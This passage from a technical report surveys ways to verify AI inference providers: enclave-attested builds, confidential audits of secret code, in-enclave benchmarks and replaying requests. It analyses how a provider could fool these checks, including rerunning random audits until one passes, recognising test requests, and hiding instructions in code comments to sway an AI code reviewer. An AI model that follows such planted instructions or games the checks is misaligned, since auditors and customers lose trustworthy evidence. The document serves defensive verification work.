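3. Software in the sandbox downloads the source and the build instructions, hashes them, and gives the hash to the supervisor, which accepts one such hash and refuses any replacement.
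4. The sandbox follows the build instructions and gives the supervisor the hash of the finished binary.
5. The hardware signs the image's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash together. The result is a build certificate.
6. The build service records the certificate in a transparency log, and the host destroys the enclave.

The build needs a sandbox because it runs scripts that come with the source, and a hostile script could tamper with anything it can reach. The launch measurement would not reveal this tampering. But the supervisor stores the source hash before any script runs, and the sandbox keeps the scripts from reaching the stored hash.

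The certificate shows that these instructions, applied to this source, produced this file, but not that they compiled anything. The instructions could instead download a finished binary and output that, so an auditor who reads the source has to read the build instructions too. At an AI company, the instructions would probably pull in cached components and the chip vendor's closed libraries. Hugenroth and colleagues want every such input to have its own build certificate or a reproducible build, but only the chip vendor could provide either for its libraries.

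### What the design protects against

Hugenroth and colleagues trust the enclave hardware, its signed reports and the transparency log. They assume that the code-hosting website, the build service, the cloud company and the staff of all three may be hostile, and that attackers may control the network.

In 2020, attackers got into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and replaced a source file during the build. The company's code repository never changed, so reviewing it could not have revealed the attack, and the altered updates went out to businesses and government agencies. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that an attestable build would have exposed the tampering through a changed measurement or a failed attestation. Attestable builds do not protect against a back door in the source code itself.

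They also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. It found attacks only when the person receiving the binary skipped the checks. This result assumes the hardware is sound. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon both supplies the security hardware and runs the cloud, so in practice its users still have to trust the cloud company. The design would also work on AMD's or Intel's enclaves.

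Keeping the source secret was not one of their goals, though they say the design can be adapted for it. In the prototype, however, a program outside the enclave supplies the temporary password for downloading the source, so a dishonest host could presumably use that password to download the source itself. *Kettle*, a later system from the company Confidential.ai, avoids this problem by having the developer check the build enclave's measurement before sending the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

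Keeping the source code secret also makes more attacks matter. Many known attacks on enclaves let someone spy on the memory without changing it, which does no harm to a build of public code but could expose private code. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that developers who want secrecy also cut off the build's internet access, so that no script can send the source out.

### Why the build does not have to be repeatable

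An attestable build records one run, so nobody has to repeat it. If the compiler writes the time into the binary, two runs on the same source might produce binaries with different measurements, such as `7c3a` and `2f60` (invented, like all the hashes in this section). Each run has its own certificate, and a customer needs only the one for the binary in use.

This would help with several of the builds that failed in the study of 115 deployments, such as those that generate a new certificate every time. It would also help with GPU code from a compiler that puts random numbers in its output.

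Repeatable builds are still useful when a chip maker finds a serious flaw in its enclaves. The chip maker withdraws its approval of the affected firmware, certificates signed under that firmware stop being valid, and the company has to run the build again on repaired machines. If the new binary differs from the old one, the company must also install it on every server. A repeatable build would produce the same binary, so only the certificate would change.

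A repeatable build can also run in three enclaves, each on hardware from a different vendor. If the binaries are identical, a customer can rely on them as long as she believes at least one of the vendors is trustworthy, even if she doesn't know which. When the source is secret, this raises the risk of a leak, because the code is in three places and breaking any one enclave can expose it.

### What the prototype built and what it cost

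Hugenroth and colleagues deliberately chose difficult software, building five packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible, along with the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and four smaller programs. None needed source changes, and adapting a project's automated build usually meant editing fewer than ten lines.

| | Ordinary machine | Enclave, standard sandbox | Enclave, hardened sandbox |
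|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

The standard sandbox made the whole set about 14% slower, and the hardened one about 62%. Starting an enclave added another 42 seconds on average, which a build service could avoid by keeping a few enclaves running. Some small projects built faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps all its files in memory.

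These overheads seem low enough for a company that releases software every week. But the 11 projects did not include an inference server or any code for NVIDIA's GPU compiler. Kernels that the server compiles after it starts would still need the separate treatment described earlier.

### Adding an audit of the same source

A build certificate shows a customer that `7c3a` came from source with the hash `4d10`. If she can't read the source, she can't learn anything about the code from either hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a second certificate that gives her some information about the code behind `4d10`.

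Property-based attestation certifies what a program does instead of which program it is. Sadeghi and Stüble set out the general principle in 2004, arguing that people who rely on a program care about its properties, not its exact bytes. Earlier schemes depended on someone who could inspect the program and vouch for it, but that person's signature doesn't prove that they inspected anything. Proof-carrying code, a related method, attaches a mathematical proof to the binary, but only someone who has the binary can check the proof.

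Imamura, a researcher at the Japanese company Acompany, replaces the human auditor with a program that runs in an enclave. The program receives the secret source code and runs whatever tools the parties want, such as a scanner for common security mistakes, a fuzzer (which feeds a program random inputs to make it crash) or a formal proof checker. The hardware then signs the verdict together with the source hash.

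The two certificates sign these values, where H is the hash function:

- build: H(source hash, build settings hash, binary's measurement)
- audit: H(source hash, build settings hash, hash of any private extras, audit settings, verdict)

The private extras might be a formal proof that the developer wants checked but not published. The audit settings are public, since nobody could interpret the verdict without them.

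### The check in seven steps

The small server from the worked example now has secret source code, and the company wants to convince a customer that the server doesn't store prompts. The build program and the audit program are both public.

1. The company sends its source to both enclaves. The build enclave certifies that source `4d10` with build settings `88f2` gives a binary with the measurement `7c3a`. The audit enclave certifies that source `4d10` with settings `88f2` passed a test for code that stores prompts.
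2. The company installs the binary on its server.
3. It sends the customer both certificates, which contain neither the source nor the binary.
4. The customer asks the server for an attestation report, which gives the measurement `7c3a`.
5. She computes the measurement of the public build program and gets `c5e7`. She confirms that genuine hardware running `c5e7` signed the build certificate and that the signed hash matches the values the company sent her.
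6. She does the same for the audit program, whose measurement is `19ab`.
7. She compares the certificates. Both contain `4d10` and `88f2`, and the `7c3a` in the build certificate is also the measurement the server reported.

The auditor now knows that the running software was built from source code that passed the test, even though she hasn't seen the code. The company could try to cheat in several ways, but each would produce a mismatch.

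| What the company tries | What the customer finds | Step |
|---|---|---|
| It audits clean source but builds from source that keeps prompts | The audit certificate contains `4d10` and the build certificate `e06b` | 7 |
| It audits and builds clean source but runs another binary | The server reports `b91e` instead of `7c3a` | 7 |
| It changes "fail" to "pass" in the verdict | The values no longer match the signed hash | 6 |
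| It uses a modified audit program that passes everything | The audit enclave's measurement isn't `19ab` | 6 |

The company can show the same certificates to every customer and use them for every server that runs the binary. Only the report in step 4 has to be fresh.

Hashes protect the company's secrets less well when the hidden file is short. If there were only 1,000 plausible versions of the build settings, a customer could hash all of them and find the one that gives `88f2`. Imamura assumes that the hidden files are too varied to guess, which is reasonable for a large program. A company could add a random string to a short file to make it harder to guess. The verdict can also reveal secrets, for instance if a scanner's report quotes the lines it flags, so the company would probably want the audit program to release only a pass or a count.

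The certificates don't cover shared libraries or settings files that the server loads later, so the server's own attestation has to.

### How little the first version does

Imamura has built only a small part of this. His prototype checks the syntax of a single Python script and scans it with Bandit, an open-source tool that looks for security problems in Python code. It does this in an Intel SGX enclave and produces a signed report containing the script's hash and the results.

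The prototype shows that an existing scanner can run in an enclave without changes to its method. But it only generates the audit certificate and doesn't include a build enclave or the customer's side of the check. Imamura gives no running times. An inference server also contains C++ and GPU code, which a Python scanner can't analyse. Having an AI model review the code would require an enclave with a GPU.

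### Benchmarks inside an enclave

The same method works for a model's weights, which need no build certificate because nobody compiles them. Schnabl and colleagues had already built a version of this in 2025. As in TRUCE, the company and the auditor each encrypt their material for the enclave. The enclave runs the test and signs a single overall score together with the hashes of all the inputs.

In their design, a second enclave serves the model to users after the test, and it stops if the weights it receives don't match the hash in the audit certificate. Each answer can come with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its score. A user who gets a harmful answer could show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the test. The Gemini test had no such link to the public service.

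Schnabl and colleagues also have an enclave quantise a model and sign the hashes of the original and quantised versions. This proves which model the quantised version was made from, but the two may still behave differently, so the auditor should test the one that customers use.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves had no access to a GPU, so the model ran on CPU cores with its weights quantised to four bits.

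| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

(A token is a word or part of a word. The graphics processor ran the model without quantisation.)

Schnabl and colleagues say that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor. By their own figures, that ratio applies to the four cores without an enclave, and the enclave cost

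5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

times as much. Most of the difference comes from the missing graphics processor. The enclave made the four cores only about 10% slower, and it doubled the cost mainly because it needed a machine twice the size, with half the cores left for the host. An answer of 200 tokens would take nearly two minutes in the enclave and about one second on the graphics processor.

They expected that an enclave with a graphics processor might cost as little as five times the normal price, but did not test one. The vendor's figures and the *OpenPcc* measurements reported earlier suggest that the added cost is much smaller. Cost is therefore unlikely to be what prevents a company from running such tests today.

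### Asking a model to read the code

A customer may want to know something broader than benchmarks and scanners can check, such as whether any part of the server mishandles her data. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) suggests giving the private code to an AI model that both sides have agreed to trust.

In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The regulator and the business agree on a model and a fixed prompt, which tells the model to answer YES only if private user data is stored dangerously. The model can read the company's code, but the system outputs only YES or NO and keeps nothing afterwards. Because the output is a single bit, the model can't reveal much of the code even if it misbehaves. They propose using the same method during attestation, where the model would check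 the secret parts of an enclave's program against the user's concerns.

The paper calls the result a "soft guarantee" because models make mistakes. In its trial, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to check whether a colouring of a simple network was valid, and it was right 35% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model from 2024, so the trial is weak evidence of how well current models review code.

A better model would not stop the company from tailoring its code to pass the review. Customers can confirm which model did the review only if it is public, but then the company can run the same model with the same prompt in private and rewrite its code until the answer is NO. It could even hide instructions to the model in the code's comments. Shumailov and colleagues note the general problem that open models make it easier to prepare deceptive inputs in advance. The auditor could make this harder by choosing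 the model and prompt only after receiving the source hash.

### Favourable audits and missed faults

A company can also simply repeat an audit until it passes. AI reviews and fuzzing involve chance, so the same code may fail on one run and pass on the next. If a faulty program had a 10% chance of passing each time, the probability of at least one pass in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The company would show customers the audit that passed and discard the ones that failed. Imamura acknowledges this and writes that a verdict means only that this audit gave these results, "not 'no audit ever failed.'" He recommends that customers decide which audit settings they require and refuse any others.

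That stops a company from searching for an easy test, but not from repeating a random one until it passes. Customers could also require the audit enclave to record each audit in a public log before starting it. If the company controls the host, it could switch off an audit that was going badly, but the log would then contain an audit without a verdict.

Even a single honest pass can mean little. A fuzzer that finds nothing shows only that the program didn't fail on the inputs tried. A formal proof can be much stronger, but it covers only the property that someone wrote down. Imamura leaves it to the people relying on the tools to judge their quality. A source scanner would probably have missed many of the serious problems at WhatsApp, since they concerned how Meta stored a bootloader, kept its logs and supplied settings from outside the enclave.

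### Trusting the builder, the auditor and the compiler

In steps 5 and 6, the customer computed the measurements `c5e7` and `19ab` herself, which was possible because the build and audit programs were public. If the company supplied those values instead, it could write a build program that signed anything, and she would have to trust the company again. Imamura therefore requires both programs either to have public source and reproducible builds or to be available as public binaries.

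The method still needs a reproducible build, or at least a binary that someone has inspected, but for two general-purpose programs instead of a whole inference stack. Many companies could share these programs, which would justify a careful review. The programs may not be small, however. The image that Hugenroth and colleagues used was about 1.5 gigabytes because it included the compilers, and they left verifying all of it for later.

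A malicious compiler in that image would break the link. It could read source containing `keep_prompts = 0` and produce a binary that keeps prompts. The source would pass the audit, the build enclave would accurately record the output, and all seven steps would succeed. Ken Thompson described a worse version in 1984, in which the compiler also detects when it is compiling its own source code and inserts the malicious behaviour into the new copy, even if that source is clean.

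David Wheeler's remedy is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler and use the result to check the original. This works well for compilers with public source. An AI company that designs its own chips may have a compiler it wants to keep secret, in which case nobody outside the company could make the comparison.

Certificates make it easier to recover from a bad compiler. The compiler is part of either the image or the build's recorded inputs, so anyone who discovers the problem can search the log for every binary that compiler produced. The developers can then withdraw and rebuild those binaries.

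### Who should host the machines

People with physical access to enclave hardware have been able to forge attestation reports. A company that hosted its own audit enclave might then fake a passing result, and an outside host might steal the company's source code.

Imamura proposes that a neutral third party run the build and audit machines. He considers cloud providers natural candidates, since they guard their data centres closely and often keep the locations secret. But some cloud providers also develop AI models. Google, for example, would not be a neutral host for an audit of Gemini, and a rival developer might not want its source code on Google's machines.

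Neutral hosting also leaves step 4 unprotected. The report that gives `7c3a` comes from the server that answers requests, and a large AI company may own that server. If the company forged this report, genuine build and audit certificates would describe software that wasn't running. Customers would be better protected if the company rented its servers from someone else, or if outsiders inspected them.

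### Where to record the certificates

In 2023 Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a "code transparency service", a transparency log for signed claims about software. As Imamura describes it, the claims can be about source releases, builds, reviews, policies or deployed programs, and whoever registers one gets a receipt. A customer's software could reject any certificate without a receipt.

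The service records who claimed what, but it doesn't define how to audit secret code or what a verdict should mean. Imamura sees his certificates as one kind of claim the service could record.

Human auditors could use the same record. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest log entries in which an auditor signs the hash of the source she reviewed. This would have helped at WhatsApp, where Trail of Bits read all the source but had no evidence that the image was built from it. With an attestable build, a consultant could read the code confidentially and sign `4d10`, and the build certificate would connect her review to `7c3a`. The public would still have to trust her judgement, but she could look for problems that no scanner detects.

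The log could also record withdrawals of approval. Hugenroth and colleagues describe a short proof that a binary was built from particular source code, that someone audited that code to an accepted standard, and that nobody has since withdrawn approval. A customer's software could request an up-to-date proof without searching the whole log.

### Why not use a purely mathematical proof

In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its source code compiles to a given binary without revealing the source. Customers would not have to trust a chip maker, and physical access to a machine would not help anyone forge the proof.

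The obstacle is the amount of computation. The company has to express every operation of the compiler in mathematical form, and in current systems the computation needed for making the proof, checking it or both grows with the complexity of the work being proved. Newer systems can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly, so nobody has to translate the compiler by hand, but the proof still takes a lot of computation. Imamura concludes that a full software build, a fuzzing campaign or an AI code review is too large for this method, though he gives no measurements. An enclave, by contrast, runs the existing compiler and slows it by a roughly constant factor.

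Research on the question has only begun. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes itself as the first study of zero-knowledge proofs for compilation, and aims for a compact proof that people can check long after the build. If the proofs come to require less computation, they will probably be used first for small programs that rarely change, such as the server code that checks the hash of the weights.

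## Checking a provider by re-running its requests

An auditor can also check a service by re-running some of its past requests, without verifying the build. The provider keeps a record of each request and answer. The auditor picks some requests at random, runs them on the model and software the provider says it used, and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. If the provider sent a request to a cheaper model, the new answer should differ from the recorded one.

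Providers sometimes serve something other than the model they name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the developer's published weights.

The check works only if the provider can't rewrite its record afterwards. The provider could send the auditor a hash of each request and answer as it serves them, before it knows which ones she will pick to re-run. Customers would also need a way to confirm that the recorded answers are the ones they received.

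### Why the same request can give different results

A service picks words using random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. If the provider records the seed, the auditor can repeat the choices. The remaining differences between the two runs come from rounding.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The order changes the answer:

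(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

A chip that keeps only three digits can get different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions for each word, so small rounding differences can still accumulate.

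A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and then combines their partial totals. The GPU kernel determines the split, and the software chooses the kernel partly by the size of the matrices. That size depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is.

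These differences matter when two words have almost the same score, because rounding can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random word choice switched off, gave 80 different answers.

### When repeated runs match exactly

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his bit-exact study that most of this variation is predictable. He ran Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models on rented NVIDIA processors, using unmodified versions of two open libraries, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. He left off the settings that force repeatable results because they can slow a server. He then compared word probabilities and internal values, typically for texts of 10,000 tokens.

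Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the hardware, software, weight format, division of work and batch size stayed the same. Results also matched across different physical cards of the same model. The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their content never did.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports similar measurements on models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical results, but results in PyTorch changed with the batch size. With one 8-bit format, results also changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. A provider using such a format would have to record the whole batch.

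Cankaya's claim excludes software that uses atomic floating-point additions. In an atomic addition, many parts of the processor add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on memory delays and temperature, so the provider cannot usefully record it. Cankaya found this problem only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. Qwen 3 8B gave different results on each run with one such kernel and identical results with another. Atomic additions have become rare in inference, but training software still uses them in several places.

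For software without them, Cankaya lists five things the provider has to record:

- the model of processor;
- the exact weights, in the format used;
- how the processors divided the work, both for reading prompts and for writing answers;
- the versions of all software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it usually takes one integer per step. If the server processes some prompts while generating answers to others in the same step, the provider must also record each request's length and stage. The auditor also needs the seed and sampling settings, which this list omits because it covers only the arithmetic.

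The provider can store a hash of a few values from the model's last layer instead of every intermediate value, since almost any change earlier in the computation would alter those last-layer values.

### Re-running requests on ordinary processors

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA processors (the A100, H100, L40 and L40S) on an ordinary CPU. It adds numbers in the same order as the chip. For functions such as exponentials, it looks up the chip's output in a table he made by trying every possible input. One of these tables takes up four gigabytes.

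He tested the program on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Each of its layers has an attention block, which relates words to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. In the main tests of the feed-forward block, the program's results matched those of all four processors exactly. They also matched all 71 million values he compared in an attention block at 4,000 tokens, and a complete pass through the model on the A100.

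The one exception was a 100-token text on the H100, where NVIDIA's library selected a closed kernel that the program did not model, and 37.9% of the values in one step differed. The problem did not occur at 250 tokens. The program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word. Cankaya notes that most leading models are of this type.

### What rounding reveals about the system

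Because rounding depends on the system, it can help identify which system a provider used. Cankaya compared seven NVIDIA products. Two versions of the A100 gave identical results. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 also matched one another, but all other pairs differed. An auditor could therefore catch a provider that claimed to use H100s but used A100s, though she couldn't tell an H100 from an H200.

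An auditor can detect less if she re-runs the requests on a different type of processor without emulation. Cankaya re-ran requests from one type of processor on another and measured, as a ratio, how much a misreported setting added to the differences between the processors. A ratio near 1 means the setting added nothing noticeable.

| What the provider misreports | Ratio when reading prompts | Detectable |
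|---|---|---|
| Which of two 4-bit weight formats it used | 26.7 | Yes |
| Which attention software it used | 10.5 | Yes |
| Batch size | 1.08 | No |
| Which of two kernels it used for the same weight format | 0.99 | No |
| How many processors shared the work | 0.90 | No |

To detect the last three, the auditor needs the same hardware or an exact emulation of it. Even then, a change shows up only if it affects the rounding. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, for example, the batch size often did not affect how the model processed them.

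### Checks that allow for small differences

An auditor who can't match every bit can measure whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain. Karvonen and colleagues do this by feeding the recorded request and answer to a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than writing the answer again, because the model can process all the words at once. At each position, the model gives every possible token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*, and the seed determines a random number *gᵢ*. With randomness setting *T* (the "temperature"), the server should pick the token with the highest value of

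zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

If the recorded token has the highest value, its penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty is the gap between the highest value and the recorded token's value. If the auditor's top token has a value of 8.31, a recorded token at 8.30 could easily result from rounding, but one at 5.10 is suspicious. Honest runs agreed on more than 98% of tokens, so the auditor averages the penalties over many tokens.

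The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, with honest runs on several hardware setups. Each number is the chance that a faulty batch gets a worse average than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
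| 8-bit storage for the model's working memory | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 |

Matching the provider's hardware let them detect even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

The provider can make the check more sensitive by also sending a compressed summary of the model's internal values. Using these summaries, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, with a score above 0.999. But a summary shows only that the text passed through the right model, not that the model wrote it. A provider could insert an advertisement into an answer, run the altered text through the declared model, and send a valid summary.

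In November 2025, they also checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two gave results consistent with the precision they advertised, and the other three differed more from the reference. At least two of those three used an older conversation format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A poor score therefore shows that the provider used a different setup, but not necessarily a worse model. These tests used a temperature of zero, which needs no seed. A dishonest provider could recognise such requests and serve only those correctly.

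*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation, based on measurements from four types of graphics processor. If someone disputes a result, the two sides narrow the disagreement down to one operation and check only that. None of the paper's attacks got past these tolerances, and honest runs caused no false alarms. With only theoretical worst-case limits, which are much looser, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared internal values across very different machines and could still clearly distinguish a quantised model on a graphics processor from the original on a Mac.

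Any tolerance gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat, and accepting more kinds of honest system usually requires more tolerance. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) measured this for quantised weight files, which an auditor can check by repeating the conversion from the original weights. The smallest detectable alteration was between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, and it grew as the auditor had to accept a wider range of software environments.

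Another approach is to use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) converts models to integer arithmetic and compares hashes of their outputs. But the converted model only approximates the original, so the provider would have to serve a slightly different model.

### How many requests to check

Suppose that a provider sends 1% of requests to a different system, and that the auditor can recognise every such request when she re-runs it. The chance that 300 random checks catch at least one is

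1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of requests affected, but hardly at all on whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. Cankaya's working paper from June 2026, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, calculates that 300 checks would catch a provider that diverts 0.1% of requests only about 26% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 3,000 checks.

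False alarms complicate this for methods that allow a tolerance. If the checks wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, an honest provider also has a 95% chance of at least one alarm in 300 checks. The auditor would have to count alarms and would expect about three from an honest provider and about six from one that diverts 1% of its requests. Exact matching avoids this problem if the provider's records are accurate.

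Averaging over many answers doesn't solve it either. If 1% of the answers come from the wrong model, they shift the average only about a hundredth as much as a full replacement would. The auditor therefore needs a method that works on single answers. Answers in the usage data that Cankaya cites average about 600 tokens, which is probably enough to detect 4-bit weights but not the subtler faults in the table.

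Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day, at 6,000 tokens each, would take about three server CPUs for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, or at least 30 with the overhead of emulation. For ten times as many requests of 100,000 tokens each, he gives about 275 CPUs before emulation overhead. But his own assumption that the CPUs run at 60% of their peak speed implies about 460, so the total with emulation would be thousands of CPUs.

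### Whether the provider has to freeze its software

A common objection to exact replay is that it requires the whole inference stack to stay fixed. If a single component behaves differently, the replayed output may not match the original, and any update might introduce such a component. The provider can't fix the component itself if it belongs to a vendor's closed library. Yao and colleagues add that forcing repeatable results means giving up well-developed vendor libraries and redesigning many parallel sums by hand.

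According to Cankaya, the provider can update its software whenever it likes, as long as it records which versions produced each answer. He used the query functions in NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library to list which kernel the library chose for each matrix size. He could match the kernels in his catalogue to four patterns of addition without seeing their source code.

This answer is fairly convincing for inference, but it moves much of the work to the auditor. She has to keep every old version, including custom kernels, and update the emulator when a vendor changes its library. The closed kernel on the H100 shows that a vendor can add something the emulator doesn't cover. In that case, she could run the same closed binary on the same processor, which would reproduce the result without explaining it. The record must also include any kernels that the server chose by timing them at startup.

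Some providers may prefer kernels that give the same result at every batch size. An earlier set of these kernels cut the number of requests a server could handle by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the ones it built for its V4 models. Such kernels make replay easier, but they also prevent the auditor from detecting a false batch size from the outputs. This matters if she wants to know whether the provider was running undeclared work alongside the declared requests.

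### Who can re-run a secret model

The auditor can't re-run a request without the weights and software, so Karvonen and colleagues say outsiders cannot use their method on closed models. A company can use it to check its own servers, or give an appointed auditor access to a trusted copy.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the weights at the provider. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and sends the customer hashes of the values that pass between blocks of layers. The customer later chooses some blocks at random, and an enclave on the provider's side re-runs only those blocks and reports whether the results match within a tolerance. The enclave needs enough memory for one block instead of the whole model.

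The customer has to trust this enclave and its checking program, but that program could be much simpler than the inference stack. She also needs to know the hash of the model the provider agreed to use.

Checking only some blocks makes small changes harder to find. Suppose that a model has 20 blocks and the provider alters one of them for 1% of requests. If the customer checks one random block in each of 300 requests, her chance of catching the change falls from 95% to

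1 − (1 − 0.01/20)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14.

Replacing the whole model would normally alter every block, so one block would be enough to expose it.

Cankaya's working paper describes a way to re-run requests on a fast machine that the auditor doesn't trust. A small device that the auditor does trust sends the machine the inputs but not the provider's claimed result, so the machine can't copy it. The device then compares the machine's output with that result. Because the machine sees the weights, Cankaya places the whole setup inside the provider's building and restricts what can leave.

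### What matching results cannot rule out

Replay cannot detect secret logging, because saving a prompt doesn't change the answer. In the worked example, replay would miss the line `keep_prompts = 1` even if the auditor checked every request and every answer matched bit for bit.

Code that activates only on rare inputs is also hard to catch. If undeclared code changes one answer in a million, 300 random checks have about a 0.03% chance of including a changed answer. If the rare behaviour is in the declared weights or software, replay would reproduce it and the outputs would match. The auditor would have to find it by testing the model or reading the code.
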